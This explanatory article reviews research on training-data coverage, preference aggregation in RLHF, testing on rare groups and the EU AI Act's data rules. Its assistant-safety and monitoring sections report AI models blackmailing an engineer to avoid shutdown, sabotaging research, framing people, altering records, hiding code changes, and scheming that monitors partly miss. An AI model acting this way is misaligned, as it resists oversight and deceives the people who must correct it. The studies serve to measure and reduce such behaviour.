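| Training | Score in collision scenes | Score in ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation and predicted scores, no collision data | 0.266 | 0.831 |
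| Predicted scores only, no collision data | 0.336 | 0.833 |
| One collision batch per 15 ordinary batches | 0.404 | 0.835 |
| One per 10 | 0.415 | 0.832 |
| One per 5 | 0.411 | 0.802 |

The planner did worse in ordinary driving when it was trained with one collision batch for every five ordinary ones, partly because the car made slower progress. It did no better in collision scenes than with one in ten. So the amount of rare data matters, much as it does for languages.

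Nearly half of the improvement in collision scenes came from dropping imitation, before the planner was trained on any collision data. Learning the consequences of each path seems to have prepared it for some dangers that copying ordinary drivers did not. But the test collisions came from the same generator as the training collisions, so the collision data might help less with other hazards.

### A gap in Claude's safety training

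Developers of AI assistants face a similar choice between adding the missing situations to the training data and teaching something more general. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, published tests that placed AI models in fictional dilemmas. Models from several companies sometimes took seriously harmful actions in them, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 models did this mainly because of a gap in their safety training. Most of that training consisted of chats in which the assistant had no tools, while the tests put it in charge of tasks such as reading and answering a company's email. They also considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, or whether it was a side effect of training for other skills.

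On this account, a model that reaches a gap in its training falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AI systems that misbehave. Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a different name, and later rounds of training reduced the misbehaviour rather than increasing it. This evidence is indirect, but it fits this explanation better than the other two.

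The researchers first tried adding the missing situations to the training data. They generated scenarios very similar to the tests and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training data | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
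|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Near-identical scenarios, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-identical scenarios, responses that reason about ethics | 29 million | About 3% |
| More of these reasoned responses | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Covering the situation in the training data had surprisingly little effect by itself. Every transcript showed the right behaviour in a scene much like the test, but the rate fell by only 7 points.

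The responses with more ethical reasoning did far better, but they may have differed in other ways that also helped. The researchers generated new responses rather than just adding reasons to the existing ones. To do this, they gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to let humans make final decisions, and removed these instructions before training.

In the advice data, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it, without any tools. These conversations look much less like the tests than the generated scenarios do, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios.

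The quality of the assistant's advice seems to have mattered much more than the quality of the users' questions. After drafting each response, a model rewrote it to fit Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, not much better than with no extra training. Leaving out a separate step that improved the users' questions raised the rate only from about 1% to 2%.

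### What carried over to other tests

Training on scenarios nearly identical to a test's can also make the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training reduced misbehaviour on the tests it resembled but not in a broader automated audit, where the model trained on advice did best. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Those two models differ in other ways, so the audit is better evidence.

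In a separate experiment, training on fictional stories in which AI systems behave well and on documents about the constitution reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

More varied situations also helped. The researchers took existing chat exercises, kept the users' requests, and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the task, along with more varied background instructions. Models trained on a mix that included these exercises improved somewhat faster on the tests. Broadening coverage this way took little effort, since nobody had to write new dilemmas.

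The tests cover only a few of the ways an assistant could cause harm. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes a wider search through simulated workplaces that found agents altering records, hiding a code change or mislabelling a transcript. A low blackmail rate is weak evidence that an assistant will avoid failures like these.

### Explaining rules or adding more of them

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the value of reasons more directly in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained a model on documents that discuss what behaviour its developer wants and why, then on examples of that behaviour.

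In a simple demonstration, two copies of a model were trained on the same statements of preference about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained the preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. Since the cheese examples were identical, the difference came from the explanations.

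They then compared three ways of writing the same five core rules for AI agents. One version stated only the rules, another also explained the reasons behind them, and the third broke them into many narrower subrules. The second and third versions were equally long, and both reduced misbehaviour overall compared with the bare rules.

Explanations had a clearer advantage against one failure, in which a model twists its own safety rules to justify harm. The table shows how often this happened in two model families.

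| Version | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is better evidence that teaching reasons helps than the drop from 15% to 3% in Claude, because each version used the same amount of text. However, it compares ways of describing good behaviour and doesn't test the effect of varying the range of situations in the examples.

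Another of their experiments suggests that documents about principles may partly substitute for more examples. Training on these documents and examples from ordinary chats reduced misbehaviour in agent tests from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Examples with written reasoning but no documents reduced it to 48% and 14%, respectively. With as many as 80,000 examples, however, the second model did about as well without the documents. Its misbehaviour rate was then close to zero with either method, so harder tests might still show a difference.

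### Does variety help with unfamiliar failures?

A model trained on enough different situations may learn to handle new ones without anyone explaining the principle. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* on monitors, which are models that read an assistant's conversations and flag unsafe ones.

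Researchers trained a monitor on harmful chat responses and deliberately left out seven other kinds of failure. When set to flag 1% of safe conversations, the monitor caught 90.8% of the familiar failures but only 38.8% of the unfamiliar ones on average. Rates varied widely among the unfamiliar failures. The monitor caught 82.7% of conversations in which the assistant tried to control the user, but under 3% of those involving deception about tools and none of those with insecure code.

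The researchers then added six of the seven kinds of failure to the training data and tested the monitor on the seventh. An improvement could come from just one of the six resembling the seventh, so they also trained six separate monitors, each with one of the six kinds added, and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. If a monitor learns something general from variety, the one trained on all six kinds should do better than the six separate ones combined.

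It did much better at catching hidden tool use and scheming, where the assistant plans harm while trying to avoid detection, but results were similar for most kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues conclude that the benefit of diversity isn't robust. Their comparison may slightly understate that benefit, because six monitors that each flag 1% of safe conversations could together flag up to 6%. Recognising misbehaviour is also a different task from behaving well, so diversity might help assistants more than it helps monitors.

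Developers can also try to detect unfamiliar situations. When the researchers combined the monitor with a measure of how far a conversation is from the training data, it caught 44.8% of unfamiliar failures. But it also flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili, which shows that a safeguard against rare situations can wrongly flag nearly all conversations in one language. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the data behind the measure cut that rate to 7.6% without reducing the share of failures caught.

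### Generating edge cases from a rulebook

If someone has written down the rules an assistant should follow, a developer can at least list the situations that test them. Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *EDGEGEN*, automated this at the software company SAP. Their system works in several steps:

1. It extracts the five most important rules from an assistant's policy document. Five rules have 32 possible combinations, including the one where nobody tries to break any.
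2. It discards combinations that couldn't occur together.
3. It finds records in a database that make each remaining situation possible, and writes a customer's request to match.
4. It checks the facts against the database, and checks that the assistant has the tools to respond correctly.

In one example, a customer asks to exchange a water bottle for a hoodie. The shop allows exchanges only for the same type of product, so the assistant should verify the customer's identity and refuse.

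The researchers generated 15 tasks for each of three benchmarks, had GPT-5.4 attempt each task eight times, and trained six smaller models on the attempts that an automated judge marked as successful. Average progress on the test tasks improved in all 18 combinations of model and benchmark. On the airline benchmark, the weakest model gained 0.11 (from 0.26 to 0.37), but the largest gained only 0.01. Training on tasks written by people made three of the six models worse on the same benchmark.

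Training on more complicated edge cases didn't always work better. The next table shows the models' best progress on the airline tasks, by the number of rules each training task tested.

| Training tasks | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary requests | 0.39 | 0.88 |
| One rule | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Two rules | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| Three rules | 0.38 | 0.90 |

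Readers should treat the smaller model's large swings with caution because each benchmark had only 10 to 15 test scenarios. The training data also had problems. People checked ten supposedly successful attempts from each of two benchmarks and confirmed only six from the airline benchmark and four from the other.

One experiment used the tasks to improve an assistant's written instructions instead of its training. Human-written tasks, mostly requests the assistant should grant, led to a long checklist of cancellation rules. The edge cases led to a short general procedure, which was to check every policy requirement and confirm with the customer before changing anything. For a small Gemma model, average progress was 0.56 with that procedure and 0.51 with the checklist. For GPT-5.4, it was 0.80 with the instructions based on edge cases and 0.83 with those based on human-written tasks. Covering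 difficult situations can therefore help to find a general principle, although a stronger model may make good use of detailed rules.

Many difficult situations are not covered by any rules. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that developers often remove examples on which people disagree, so the training data loses the cases where values conflict. They wrote 91 prompts that involved conflicting goals, disagreement or missing information, and tested four models. Only 13.7% of the responses fully recognised and handled the difficulty, for instance by asking whether a user had permission to test a computer system. The pilot is small and its prompts are artificial, but a list of company rules would not fill the gap it describes.

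### What would settle the dispute

The evidence on driving favours covering specific situations, while the evidence on assistants favours teaching reasons. The models' earlier training may explain much of the difference. The roundabout network had learned almost nothing beyond its simulated scenes, so it could learn to stop only from those scenes. Claude had already been trained on a great deal of text about blackmail and ethics, and a small amount of good advice may have been enough to make it apply what it had learned. If so, principles will carry over best to situations a model has already learned about, and new examples will matter most for unfamiliar ones.

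None of these studies varies the situations and the reasons independently. Researchers could do so with four training sets of equal size. Two would repeat a few situations many times, and two would cover many situations a few times each. Within each pair, one set would show only good actions and the other would show the same actions with reasons. All the responses should come from the same process, because rewriting made a large difference to the advice data.

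A separate team should write the test situations after the training data is final, including some close to the training examples and others that require unfamiliar tools or involve new kinds of harm. Researchers would need to test each model in nearly 800 situations to reliably tell a 3% failure rate from a 1% rate. These situations should all be different, because repeated runs of the same few wouldn't show how well the model's behaviour carries over to new ones. For much rarer failures, researchers would have to forecast the rate instead of measuring it directly.

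If reasons teach principles that carry over to new situations, models trained on them should keep their advantage as the tests move further from the training data, even if they trained on only a few situations. If coverage matters more, models trained on many situations should do better on the distant tests, with or without reasons. It could also be that reasons help only when a model has seen them applied to enough different cases, and a developer would then need both reasons and broad coverage.

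## Whose judgements a model learns from

Most of the driving and assistant experiments started from a fixed idea of good behaviour. People agree that a car should stop for a stationary vehicle, but they often disagree about what makes a good answer from an assistant, such as when a grieving user asks for comfort. Developers then have to decide whose judgements to collect and how much weight to give each.

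### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe how it works:

1. Annotators see a prompt with two possible answers and pick the one they prefer.
2. A reward model learns from these choices to give every answer a score.
3. The developer trains the assistant to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

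The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, where r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B:

share of people who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A and a minority of 10% prefer answer B. With proportional sampling, the formula fits the data when A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the developer collects equal numbers of comparisons from the two groups, the gap is zero. If the minority supplies 25% of the comparisons, the gap is about 1.1.

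In speech recognition, oversampling speakers of a dialect only helps the model find the correct transcript of a sentence, which stays the same however many of those speakers are in the data. When groups disagree about what is good, oversampling one of them also changes what the model is trained to learn.

A developer can still separate the two effects. As in the bicycle survey, collecting 500 comparisons from each group and weighting the minority's by 0.2 and the majority's by 1.8 would bring the gap back to 2.2, and the developer would know the minority's preferences more precisely. Without the weights, each member of the minority has nine times as much influence as each member of the majority. That may be justified, but it is a decision about whose preferences should count.

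*Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to improve precision. An AI model predicts each person's preferences, and the developer pays for human labels on 20% of the comparisons. All the comparisons stay in the training set with equal weight, so extra human labels make a person's recorded preferences more accurate without increasing that person's influence on training. The developer can direct more of the human labels to a chosen group, to the people whose preferences the AI predicts worst, or to both. In tests with synthetic people and preferences, prioritising both closed 75% to 86% of the gap in predicting preferences between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels.

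### How a majority can take over

The last step of training can turn a moderate majority into near-unanimity. In an idealised version, it multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e^(β × gap), where β is the strength of the training and the gap is the difference between the two answers' reward scores. If an assistant starts out giving the two answers equally often and the gap is about 2.2, it will give A 90% of the time when β is 1 and 99.9% of the time when β is 3.

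Assistants tend to settle on one answer even where people disagree. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, gave 25 models about 2,300 everyday dilemmas and asked ten people about each. Where people were evenly divided, a model's repeated answers agreed more than 90% of the time on average. Answers from ten models of different families still agreed at least 83% of the time. The researchers had told the models to commit to one course of action, but not to choose the same one each time. The study doesn't show that reward training causes this agreement.

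Reward models may also miss disagreement that is present in their data. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that the gap between two answers' scores was about as large when annotators disagreed over which was better as when they agreed, even when the training data included every annotator's label. So a perfectly fitted reward model would produce the gap of zero in the example, but a real one might still favour one side.

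Even a model that fits the data perfectly doesn't capture how strongly people feel. A gap of zero could mean that everyone is indifferent or that two equal groups want opposite things. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two comparisons per person can under fairly mild conditions.

With more than two answers, the result also depends on which ones the annotators see. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley–Terry training combines conflicting preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers in the order A, C, B and the other 40% rank them C, B, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons. C wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with B, an average of 70%, so C gets the highest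 score. Without B, A would have beaten C by 60% to 40%.

### Community Alignment

Early preference datasets came from very few people. Anthropic's HH dataset (for "helpful" and "harmless") has 169,352 comparisons from 115 annotators, 28 of whom supplied most of the data. PRISM was much broader, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries, according to *Hidden Consensus* (2026).

A study from Meta, first released in 2025, found that recruiting a wider range of people isn't enough. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for travel tips, and chose among four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama model. The researchers had picked the other three to differ in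 values, mostly along two scales from the World Values Survey:

- Traditional values emphasise religion, family and authority, while secular-rational values emphasise reason and individual choice.
- Survival values emphasise economic and physical security, while self-expression values emphasise autonomy, diversity and participation.

People's choices varied widely within every country but followed a similar pattern across countries. Balancing the data by country would therefore have done little to capture this disagreement. By contrast, 21 language models answering in English almost always leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values, and their answers matched only 41% of human preferences.

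The figure leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, so it doesn't show that the other 59% of people disliked what the models usually write. People picked that default answer between 35% of the time (in India) and 61% (in the United States), and they may have cared more about its style or accuracy than its values.

The more important finding for data collection is that the answers developers offer to annotators are often too alike. Developers usually generate each answer independently, so if a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, a set of four will include at least one only about 15% of the time. In the other 85% of sets, annotators who want a traditional answer can't choose one, even if the panel is representative.

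Zhang and colleagues recommend negatively correlated sampling, which makes an answer less likely to appear if the set already has a similar one. They did this by asking a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values. On average, the share of sets with at least one answer reflecting traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%.

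They then tested whether a model could learn each kind of value from PRISM's prompts. They trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The table shows how often the larger of two Llama models expressed the value more strongly after training than before, so 50% means no change.

| Value | Answers from one model | Answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
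|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |

Using answers from 21 models instead of one made little difference, which suggests that the models had the same habits. An AI judge both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the test shows what a model can learn from each set of answers, but not whether people would like the outcome.

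The researchers used the method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. They had hoped the annotators would match each country's users of generative AI, but fell well short. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software, and 69% of the Indian annotators were men. All annotators needed some English, which made it harder to recruit people with less education. The researchers selected 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by education.

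### Whose opinions reward models favour

A developer who downloads a reward model also takes on the judgements of people someone else recruited. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested seven open reward models on 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Each model scored every possible answer to each question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how close they were to the answers of 60 demographic groups.

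The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. The ranking of groups by closeness was fairly similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.67. Agreement was stronger for rankings by income (0.91) than by ethnicity (0.3). Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group barely helped, and often made the match worse.

This seems to conflict with Meta's finding that assistants lean towards secular-rational and self-expression values. But Elle tested different models, mostly with data from 2024, and measured scores for survey answers instead of written replies to everyday requests. The method may also favour groups with divided opinions, because a reward model that gives all answers similar scores will appear evenly divided too. A developer should therefore test the reward model they plan to use, preferably on the kinds of answers it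 will score.

### Three ways to handle disagreement

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the question of whose judgements define success from how a model should respond when those judgements conflict. Developers can follow the average, protect the worst-served group or fit a separate model for each group. The table shows how often people would get the answer they prefer under each approach in the 90/10 example. The last row assumes that the system identifies each person's group correctly 95% of the time.

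| Approach | Majority | Minority | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the answer with the higher average score | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Protect the worst-served group | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Fit separate models | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Following the average counts everyone equally and doesn't require the developer to decide which groups matter. If people feel equally strongly, it also satisfies as many people as a single answer can.

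An average preserves more information than a majority vote. If three random annotators judge each pair in the 90/10 example and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, answer B wins just 2.8% of the time, and the gap grows from 2.2 to 3.5. Discarding the minority's judgements can be a serious mistake if the minority knows something that others don't. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) gives the example of offensive statements about a group that makes up only a small share of the annotators.

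Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, compared ways of using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to train models. Training on every rating reduced the toxicity of models' answers by 0.242, and training on average ratings reduced it by 0.229. The reduction was 0.158 with majority votes and 0.039 with only unanimous ratings. This supports averaging ratings rather than taking a majority vote, although lower toxicity doesn't show that the models served each group's preferences better.

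**Protecting the worst-served group** applies the aim of group DRO to preferences. It is most attractive when one answer could suit everyone reasonably well but averaging preferences leaves out what the minority wants. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily that can happen by training one reward model on two simulated groups with different preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
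|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

Guessing would be right half the time. Most of the minority's loss had already happened at a ratio of 2:1, which makes sense because the larger group decides which answer scores higher.

Their alternative trains the assistant to raise the reward of whichever group is currently worst off. On the same preferences, its answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. The answers of an assistant trained with one reward model on the 10:1 data won 55% and 45% of the time. Here, protecting the minority did not make the answers worse for the majority. But the test had only 50 prompts, and the result depends on how compatible the groups' wishes are. In another of their experiments, one group wanted positive film reviews and the other wanted short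 ones, and a review can easily be both.

If the groups want opposite things, as in the 90/10 example, this approach amounts to tossing a coin, and 90% of people get the wrong answer half the time. A group of 0.1% would have the same effect, so the outcome depends heavily on who counts as a group.

**Fitting separate models** avoids much of this conflict, because people who ask an assistant for advice don't all need the same answer. It also avoids a problem that *AllotNet* (2026) raises about humanitarian aid decisions, where one reward model fitted to judgements from many cultures could learn a rule that none of them holds. *MiCRo* (2025) combines several reward models, each for a different part of the population. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether a single model can infer a new person's preferences from a few of their choices.

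Separate models bring back the problem of small samples, since each group's model has less data. Demographic labels are also a poor guide to what an individual wants. Ali and colleagues found substantial disagreement about toxicity among women, among men and within every other group they compared. Chakraborty and colleagues instead grouped people by their choices. This worked perfectly after four rounds, but they had simulated two clearly different groups. If the system in the 90/10 example misidentified 10% of people, it would satisfy 90% overall, the same as always giving answer A, but the minority would be much better off.

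Some decisions also have to be the same for everyone. A website can't both remove a post and leave it up, so its moderation model needs a single standard even if every user has a personal assistant.

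## Testing a model on rare groups, and what EU law requires

Once a developer has decided what counts as a good answer, someone still has to check that every group gets good answers. A test set that mirrors the population is poorly suited to this because it contains very few cases from small groups.

### How many cases a group needs

If a model is right for a share p of a group, the 95% margin of error from n randomly chosen members is:

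margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

When a model is 90% accurate on a group, measuring that accuracy with a margin of error of 3 percentage points takes about 384 cases from the group. If the group is 1% of the population, a proportional test set would need about 38,400 cases to include that many.

| Margin wanted | Cases from the group | Proportional test set, 10% group | Proportional test set, 1% group |
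|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 138 | 1,380 | 13,800 |
| 3 points | 384 | 3,840 | 38,400 |
| 1 point | 3,457 | 34,570 | 345,700 |

The second column is the same for a group of 50,000 people and a group of 5 million, because the margin depends on the number of cases and hardly at all on the size of the group.

When a developer tests many groups, the lowest score will usually understate the model's accuracy for that group. Suppose a developer tests 20 groups with 384 cases each, and the model's true accuracy is 90% in every group. The lowest of the 20 scores will typically be about 87% by chance. The developer should retest the lowest-scoring group on new cases before concluding that the model performs poorly on it.

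### One test set for the groups and the average

A stratified test set lets a developer measure accuracy on rare groups without the huge test set that proportional sampling would require. As in the bicycle survey, the developer chooses how many cases to draw from each group, reports each group's accuracy, and weights those figures by the groups' prevalence to get the overall average.

Suppose a group makes up 1% of the population, and the test set has 400 cases from it and 1,600 from everyone else. The model gets 320 of the 400 right (80%) and 1,520 of the 1,600 (95%). Its accuracy across the whole test set is 92%, but weighting each group by its share of the population gives 0.01 × 80% + 0.99 × 95%, or 94.85%. The next table compares three ways of dividing 2,000 test cases, assuming the same accuracies.

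| Cases from the 1% group | Cases from everyone else | Margin for the group | Margin for the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (proportional) | 1,980 | 17.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 400 | 1,600 | 3.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |

Increasing the group's test cases from 20 to 400 makes its result useful and does almost no harm to the average. This is a much better trade-off than most in training, where extra data for one group can change the model's answers for everyone else.

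The calculation works only if the developer picks the 400 at random from the whole group, because patients from a single clinic may be easier or harder to diagnose than the rest. Separate sampling also helps only the groups that the developer chose to sample this way. A different 1% group that nobody thought of will still have about 20 cases.

### When a test finds no failures

A perfect score can also mislead. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is about 5% when p is 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

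For very small tests, the rule sets the limit slightly too high. For 20 trials it gives 15%, and the exact figure is 14%. So even if the model got all 20 of the small group's cases in the proportional test set right, it could still be wrong for one member in seven.

To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. Showing this for every group takes that many trials from each one. If one failure occurs in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

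### Forecasting failures too rare for a test set

Assistants answer far more queries than anyone can test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict failures in a large deployment from a small test in which none occurred.

An ordinary test records only whether each answer was bad. Researchers have instead measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000, a single try will almost certainly miss the exception.

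Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

The constants c and k depend on the model and the behaviour. If the one-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the one-in-1,000 query has 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved, and it should halve again with each further factor of ten. The one-in-10,000 query would have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the one-in-100,000 query 10⁻¹, or 10%. The researchers fitted the line to the ten highest values in each test set and extended it.

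The main experiments used up to 1,000 test queries to forecast what would happen with 10,000 or more. The queries were requests to Claude models for instructions for making 19 dangerous substances. The comparison method fitted a log-normal distribution to the logarithms of the probabilities, using all the test queries instead of the top ten.

| Forecast | Average miss | Average miss, log-normal method |
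|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the queries | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | Factor of 6 | Factor of 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

The last two rows are for tests of 1,000 queries. A miss by a factor of 50 is large, but 72% of the forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have been very far out. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. A forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

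These experiments mostly measured the probability of one exact wording, which takes little computation. When the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions, the forecasts of the highest probability were off by a factor of only 1.5 on average. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

Jones and colleagues also forecast whether some background instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving options in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points overall, but 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had yet made the model prefer the harmful option. The log-normal method's error in those cases was 18 points.

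The forecasts depend on the test queries coming from the same source as the queries in deployment. A thousand queries in English would therefore reveal little about failures in Swahili. But a developer with several hundred queries from Swahili speakers might be able to forecast failures that would otherwise take tens of thousands of queries to observe. None of the experiments tested this, and they covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test.

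### "Representative training" in statistics

Testing also takes scarce data away from training. A developer with 500 examples of a small group who puts 384 in the test set has 116 left to train on. Cross-validation is one way to avoid this. The developer splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each on four of the parts, then tests each model on the part left out of its training.

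Zhang, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning*, worked out when results from such splits are valid for the rest of the population. Their procedure has two random steps. A statistician first draws a sample in which every person has a known chance of selection, then splits it into a training set and a test set. The procedure gives "representative training" if, for every person in the population:

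average prediction when the person is in the test set = average prediction when the person is outside the sample

The averages are over all possible samples and splits. If the two sides are equal, errors on the test cases are a fair guide to errors on people outside the sample.

Suppose a statistician samples two people at random from a population of four and uses one for training and the other for testing. If Ana, one of the four, is the test example or is outside the sample, the training example is equally likely to be any of the other three people. The average prediction for Ana is therefore the same in both cases, whatever the learning algorithm.

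Simple random sampling followed by a random split always meets the condition. So does sampling people independently with different probabilities, as long as everyone sampled is equally likely to go into the training set. A developer can therefore oversample a small group and still have representative training.

The weights then come from the selection probabilities, as in the bicycle survey, which took 500 people from each group out of a population of 100,000. Each person sampled from group A stands for 19 others, and each from group B for 179. If the model is right for 300 of the 500 from A and 475 of the 500 from B, the estimate is 300 × 19 + 475 × 179 = 90,725 correct answers among the 99,000 people outside the sample, or 91.6%.

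The researchers tried the method on 10,000 satellite images, some of which showed coffee fields. They repeatedly drew samples of 200, trained models on parts of each sample and estimated the accuracy on the other 9,800 images. The average estimate was within 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy in all six comparisons.

The proof covers only models that choose their output at random according to their predicted probabilities, so a model that gives "coffee" a probability of 80% outputs "coffee" 80% of the time. Most classifiers instead output "coffee" whenever its probability is above a cut-off. The restriction applies to a prediction averaged over many splits, so a developer who tests one finished model on separate data can ignore it.

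This sense of "representative" is very different from the everyday one because it describes the procedure for drawing and splitting the data and puts no condition on what the training set contains. A procedure can meet the definition and still, by chance, produce a training set with nobody from A, and the resulting model could be useless for A. The definition guarantees only that test results are accurate on average. Zhang and colleagues present the definition as an extension of Neyman's, and scraped data can't meet either.

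### What Article 10 requires

The EU AI Act has its own version of the word. Its rules on data apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. Training, validation and test data must all be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's intended purpose. They must also have "appropriate statistical properties", including for the groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. (A provider is the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name.)

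The data must also take account of the place and setting where the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires, so records from Finnish hospitals may not be enough for a system meant for Greece. A provider can meet the requirements with one dataset or several combined.

The article doesn't define "sufficiently" or give a number. The Commission's summary on the same page, which isn't legally binding, leaves the word out and says that data must be representative and free of errors. The article requires data to be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

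Nothing in the text requires a dataset to have the same proportions as the population, though a provider who favours matching them can point to the emphasis on purpose and setting, which help define the population to match. A proportional dataset with 20 people from a 1% group would be hard to defend as having appropriate statistical properties for that group, at least if the model needs more examples to serve them.

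Oversampling is easier to reconcile with the text. Providers have to assess how much data they need, identify gaps and work out how to fill them. The rule on combining datasets seems to allow a proportional dataset alongside a second one that covers only small groups.

Article 10 gives less support for changing the training objective. Reweighting or group DRO could plausibly count among the measures it requires to prevent and mitigate bias. But it also requires the data to be representative, so a provider with almost no examples of a group probably can't comply by giving those examples more weight.

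Other parts of the article support the view that a group's share of the data often doesn't matter. Providers must state their assumptions about what the data measure, and their data practices must cover labelling. This would include asking whether a blood test is equally informative for women and men. Providers must also look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs, for example when users it serves badly stop using it. A provider could argue that data with few women are sufficient if experiments show that adding more women makes no difference. That seems a reasonable reading, but no court has ruled on it.

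Overall, the legal text is closest to coverage. Its main weakness is that it uses the same words for training and test data, which need different designs. A model may learn what it needs for a small group from other people's examples, but measuring its accuracy on that group requires testing it on data from the group's members.

### Using sensitive data to find bias

To compare a model's accuracy across ethnic groups, a developer has to know people's ethnicity. EU data protection law generally prohibits using data on ethnicity, health, religion or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This prohibition does not cover data on sex or age.

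The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, sets out an exception in a new Article 4a. It replaces a narrower one in Article 10. Providers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't do the job.
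- The provider limits re-use of the data and protects them, for instance by replacing names with codes.
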